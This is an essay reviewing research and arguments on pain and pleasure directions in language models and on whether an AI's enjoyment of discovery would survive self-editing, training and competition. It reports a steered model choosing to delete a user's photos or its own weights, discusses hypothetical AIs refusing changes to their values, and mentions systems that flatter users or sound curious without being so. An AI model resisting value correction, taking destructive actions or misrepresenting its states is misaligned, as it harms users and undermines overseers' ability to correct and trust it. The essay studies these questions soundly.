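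Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for something closer to pleasure and pain. They had the model Gemma-2-9B choose 1, 2 or 3 to win that many points. The instructions sometimes added that choosing 3 would cause it pain, or that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. The model nearly always avoided 3 when it came with pain. Moving the model's internal activity along the line between "pain" and "pleasure" shifted its preference between 2 and 3. The study doesn't establish whether the model felt anything, and part of the signal could be read from the words of the instructions alone.

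Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction for pain in 25 models. It was more active when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when the user described their own suffering, which makes it a better candidate for the model's own state than the directions in Claude. They then asked whether it worked like pain by steering a model and offering it pairs of buttons. (They had first trained this model to stop denying that it could feel pain, since the denials got in the way of the test.)

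| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's family photos and poems, not their spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, not turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 88% |
| End the conversation, not continue it | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Relieve its pain, not flip a switch that does nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |

An animal in pain usually tries to make the pain stop. The steered model chose relief less often than the unsteered one, even when relief had no downside. It chose destructive buttons instead, but it may not have preferred destruction. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. The direction clearly affects behaviour, but it seems to disrupt the model's choices more than it motivates escape.

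Williams reviews the research on Claude and two similar studies, and asks whether they have found states that do what pleasure and displeasure do, setting aside whether the states are felt. In one of the two similar studies, a small model was trained with rewards to find its way through mazes, and the researchers found a direction in its activations that tracked how well it was doing. Steering against this direction made the model doubt its answers and refuse requests. But the direction existed before the maze training, and the researchers didn't show that the model used it to compare possible moves.

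Williams concludes that the evidence doesn't yet establish even unfelt versions of pleasure and pain, though it doesn't rule them out. None of the three studies tested whether a model will act to change its own state rather than the outside situation, as a person does by taking a painkiller. They also didn't test whether the states distort attention and memory as human moods do. The directions they found might represent preferences, beliefs about emotions, or a role the model is playing.

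If a model passed all these tests, whether it feels pleasure would still depend on what consciousness is. Someone who thinks a state is felt whenever it plays the right role would have good reason to say that it does, while someone who thinks feeling requires a living body would not. Steering experiments can't decide between these views, since both predict the same behavior. The model's statements about its feelings can't decide it either, because its language for joy and grief comes from people who felt them.

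## Whether an agent would keep a pleasure it no longer needs

If an agent enjoys discovery or play, whether by design or through training, that enjoyment could still disappear. An agent able to edit its own mind might remove it, further training might wear it away, or agents without it might displace those that have it.

### Editing it out

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of what information is worth. They assume only that the AI has limited resources and wants to get as much as it can from them, not that it admires efficiency.

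They also think a capable AI without the drive would refuse to install it. They compare a pill for curiosity to their imaginary drug that makes people enjoy opening car doors. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and someone who took it might keep opening and shutting the door without ever getting in. An AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating has just as little use for a feeling that rewards investigation.

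In another of their examples, an alien offers people a pill that makes them care above all about making tiny titanium cubes. Anyone who took it would beg not to be changed back, because there would then be fewer cubes, but that later preference is no reason to take the pill. Similarly, an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to be changed into one that values happiness, even if someone told it how good it is to be happy. It can correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that it would spend some resources on its happiness and so make fewer cubes.

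If agents judge changes to themselves by what they value now, an agent that values discovery for its own sake has a reason to refuse a pill that would end its interest in discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote that limits their prediction to AIs that don't "otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove the preference. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want.

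So the prediction depends on what exactly the agent values.

| What the agent wants for its own sake | What it would do if calculation worked better than curiosity |
|---|---|
| Something else, such as cubes | Replace the curiosity |
| Knowledge | Replace it, if calculation brings more of the knowledge it wants |
| Pleasure of any kind | Keep it only if there is no cheaper source of pleasure |
| The enjoyment of finding things out | Keep it, unless something else it wants matters more |

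Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that cared about feeling good could make itself feel good all the time without needing to investigate anything.

An agent that values enjoying discovery for its own sake might still give it up. Suppose the agent values each cube at 1 and each hour of enjoyable discovery at 5, and its curiosity takes up 100 hours a year without producing anything useful. If it could make 3 cubes an hour in that time, removing its curiosity would gain 300 and lose 500, so it would keep the curiosity. If it could make 8 cubes an hour, it would gain 800 and still lose only 500, so it would remove the curiosity.

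Most people seem to value the enjoyment itself. They enjoy being curious and also approve of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that this approval depends on different parts of the brain than the drive to be curious does. A trained agent might acquire the drive without the approval, like someone who bites their nails and would happily lose the urge. The prediction that an AI would edit out its curiosity is most convincing for an agent like that, but nobody knows how common such agents would be.

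### Training it out

Training changes an agent according to its score. If an enjoyment never affects what the agent does, it doesn't change the score, so training doesn't particularly tend to remove it. The same is true of pleasure in work the agent would do anyway. A program that enjoys finding a useful proof scores as well as one that finds the same proof without enjoyment. Training is more likely to remove pleasure in useless puzzles, because it takes time from the task.

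How quickly training removes an enjoyment that lowers an agent's score depends partly on the size of the loss. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks when it ignores puzzles and at 70% when it stops to play with them. A researcher would need about 150 attempts of each kind to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't due to chance. If playing lowered the success rate only to 79%, the researcher would need about 13,000 of each. Chance obscures small differences during training in much the same way, although training involves no such test. Training can also strengthen the better behaviour only if the agent sometimes ignores a puzzle.

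*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies how an agent's behaviour changes when its surroundings reward different things. In the model, an agent can either pursue its task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation the surroundings reward one of these, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. We can apply the same mathematics to an agent that can either work or explore. If the surroundings only ever reward work, a lineage in which 1% of the copies explore grows 1% less in every generation than one in which all of them work.

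But exploring may survive if it sometimes pays and nobody can tell when. Suppose it pays in 20% of generations, work pays in the rest, and each successful copy leaves two copies. If a fraction $p$ of the copies explore, the lineage grows in the long run by a factor of

$$2\,p^{0.2}(1-p)^{0.8}$$

per generation. With 20% exploring, it grows by about 21% a generation. With 1% exploring, it shrinks by about 21%. If none explore, the whole lineage dies out the first time that only exploring pays. Yet an individual copy has the best chance of success if it always works. Selection can therefore preserve exploring that looks wasteful in any one agent, although it preserves the behaviour whether or not the agents enjoy it. (The result depends on all the copies facing the same conditions and on the unsuccessful ones leaving no copies at all.)

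A learned disposition can also outlast the conditions that produced it. One agent in the model counts how often each action has been rewarded. If exploring was rewarded in 90 of its first 100 cases, it explores 90% of the time. After 80 more cases in which only work is rewarded, the count is 90 out of 180, so it explores half the time. If it had started with 900 out of 1,000, falling to half would take 800 cases. But an agent that remembers only its last 100 cases would stop exploring altogether after 100 cases in which only work was rewarded. Brennan and colleagues found that memory also mattered in small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

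### Losing to agents that don't have it

An agent could avoid both kinds of change and still lose out to competitors. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* gives biological examples of competition removing features that use up resources but are no longer useful. Fish that live in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years, because fish that don't waste energy growing eyes do better. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over, and after 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

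In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether something similar could happen to fun. He imagines a future with *uploads*, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Unless someone limits the copying, their numbers grow faster than the economy, and average income falls until few can afford another copy. In his "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, the fittest workers do nothing but intense, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They may be conscious, but they have no games, art, friendship or discovery for its own sake.

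In a related scenario, uploaded minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs, until nobody conscious may be left. Bostrom compares uploads who prefer to do their own thinking to people who knit their own cardigans. He calls agents that stay conscious and keep such interests *eudaemonic agents*.

Bostrom is arguing against the confident belief that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so in the past. He says he isn't predicting any of these scenarios. He needs to show only that they are possible and that we have no strong reason to rule them out.

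Play and art might survive competition as a form of display. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick bird couldn't afford one, and a good joke or a difficult dance may similarly show that a person has a capable mind. But Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that display would preserve them:

- Many displays in nature evolved to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce without mates.
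- Advanced agents may have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect a mind directly.
- The displays that survive may not be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

Together these are good reasons not to rely on display, though cheap auditing requires an auditor whom everyone trusts.

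Minds might still feel pleasure even if they no longer played. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considers whether a typical upload worker would suffer or enjoy working hard. Bostrom warns against projecting our own feelings onto such workers. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but a mind suited to that life might not hate it.

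### How much a small cost matters

Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose to their rivals. They could die out because the rivals take all their resources, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

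A small cost can lead to this second outcome if agents have to pay it again and again. Suppose two populations start out equal. One grows by 10% a period, and the other, which spends a little on play, grows by 9.9%. After $n$ periods the slower one's share of the total is

$$\frac{1.099^n}{1.1^n+1.099^n}$$

Now compare a population that loses 1% of its resources once, at the start, and then grows as fast as its rival.

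| Periods | Share when growing at 9.9% against 10% | Share after a single 1% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 47.7% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 49.7% |

The slower population keeps growing even as its share of the total falls, and after 100 periods it is about 12,600 times its original size. If play used more resources and the population grew by only 5% a period, its share would be less than 1% after 100 periods.

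Nothing could really grow by 10% per period for 10,000 periods. In fewer than 2,000 periods, the descendants of a single agent would outnumber the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. At that point, a rival that started with equal numbers and grew by 9.9% per period would still have about 15% of the total. But competition can continue after growth stops. If the faster kind keeps displacing the slower kind at the same relative rate, the slower kind's share will keep falling as in the table.

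### Competing first and enjoying later

Carl Shulman, who has written about the long-term future, argues that agents who value happiness needn't keep spending resources on it while they expand. He imagines two civilisations spreading through space. One wants to fill star systems with happy people, and the other, whose members he calls Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first civilisation can behave almost exactly like the Locusts until no territory is left to claim, and only then start creating happy lives.

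Its spacecraft would have to carry extra instructions, but Shulman estimates that these might slow them by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year. Even this would eventually matter in an endless race, but the race has to end because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light years can be reached.

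This is a good reply to the claim that values other than expansion must lose. If agents can postpone the enjoyment, they get the equal growth shown in the table's last column, with a tiny loss instead of the 1%. But the reply works only if, among other conditions, the agents still want happiness when the race is over. Shulman points out that computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct errors, so random changes should be much rarer than in living things. Bostrom agrees about copying errors, but he doubts that anyone could prevent agents from changing as they learn or add new abilities.

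The agents must also be able to keep what they have claimed. A civilisation that turns from expansion to enjoyment may have to keep devoting resources to defence, and the recurring drain on them returns if its neighbours can take its territory.

Some strategies may also be too wasteful for them to copy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines locusts that burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent with other uses for galaxies wouldn't want to do this, and it couldn't persuade the locusts to stop, since they like burning galaxies. Shulman expects the happier civilisation to join in as long as the extra speed gains it more resources than it burns, and to stop when there is little left to claim. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought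 that serious measures would be necessary if attackers had too much of an advantage in space.

Even if all this works, Shulman's plan preserves the aim of enjoyment better than the enjoyment itself, because the agents may have no more fun than the Locusts during the race. That may be acceptable to those who care about total happiness in the long run, but less so to an agent that wants to keep enjoying discovery now. There might also be less left to discover by the end, since the race would have given everyone a reason to find out anything useful.

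Carlsmith also considers whether some of these good things would survive competition because they are inseparable from what makes an agent competitive. He thinks any intelligent agent able to reflect on itself might be conscious. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure always comes with getting what one wants. If it did, premise 4 would be false, but competition couldn't remove pleasure from agents that sometimes get what they want.

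### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents if competition turns out to work against them. One is to prevent other kinds of agents from arising. He rejects this as the main solution because it might require a completely static society, and because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. The other is to change which agents do best, for example by taxing agents that hand mental tasks over to programs and subsidising those that keep their interests. This would still allow agents without feelings, which would often be useful.

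A small tax would be enough if enjoyment cost little. In the example of the two populations, taking about 0.09% of the faster-growing one's holdings each period would make them grow equally fast, even if the revenue benefited no one. But the tax would have to apply everywhere, which would be hard to achieve. A country that imposed it alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so the same competition would continue between countries.

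Bostrom therefore thinks that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code. He acknowledges that trying to create one might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Sotala doubts that a singleton would work, and expects all such efforts to fail. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but worries that such limits could bring totalitarian control or an end to experiment and growth.

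### Selection among AI agents today

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes competitive pressure from selection pressure, because agents can compete even where they can't adapt. Competition gradually removes a trait only if the losers change or others replace them.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. These agents differed only in their written instructions, and each earned 100 units for any answer. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered versions of the most profitable agents' instructions. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback.

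In one market, agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote and nothing for wrong answers. They started with 1,000 units and at first wrote an average of 309 tokens per problem. At that rate, an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" had spread. Accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, although nobody had rewarded mistakes. In another market, where tokens were free and each wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% and the agents wrote more. When the researchers replaced agents at random, neither accuracy nor length changed significantly.

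The experiment didn't involve enjoyment, and the underlying model never changed. But it shows that selection can remove something it doesn't directly penalize, if that thing depends on something it does penalize. If an agent's curiosity led it to write long passages of exploratory reasoning, charging by the token could select against the curiosity even if the agent's customers liked it. The curiosity might survive where the reasoning improved answers that people checked and paid for.

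*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems face different selection pressures from animals, because people select AI systems for usefulness rather than for survival and reproduction. It predicts that this will produce submissive systems that flatter their users and have no desire for control. If so, whether an agent keeps its enjoyment may depend less on the Locusts' kind of competition than on what customers want. Many people may prefer an assistant that seems interested in their questions. But they can judge only how interested it seems, so an agent could go on sounding curious after it had lost the enjoyment, or without ever having had it.
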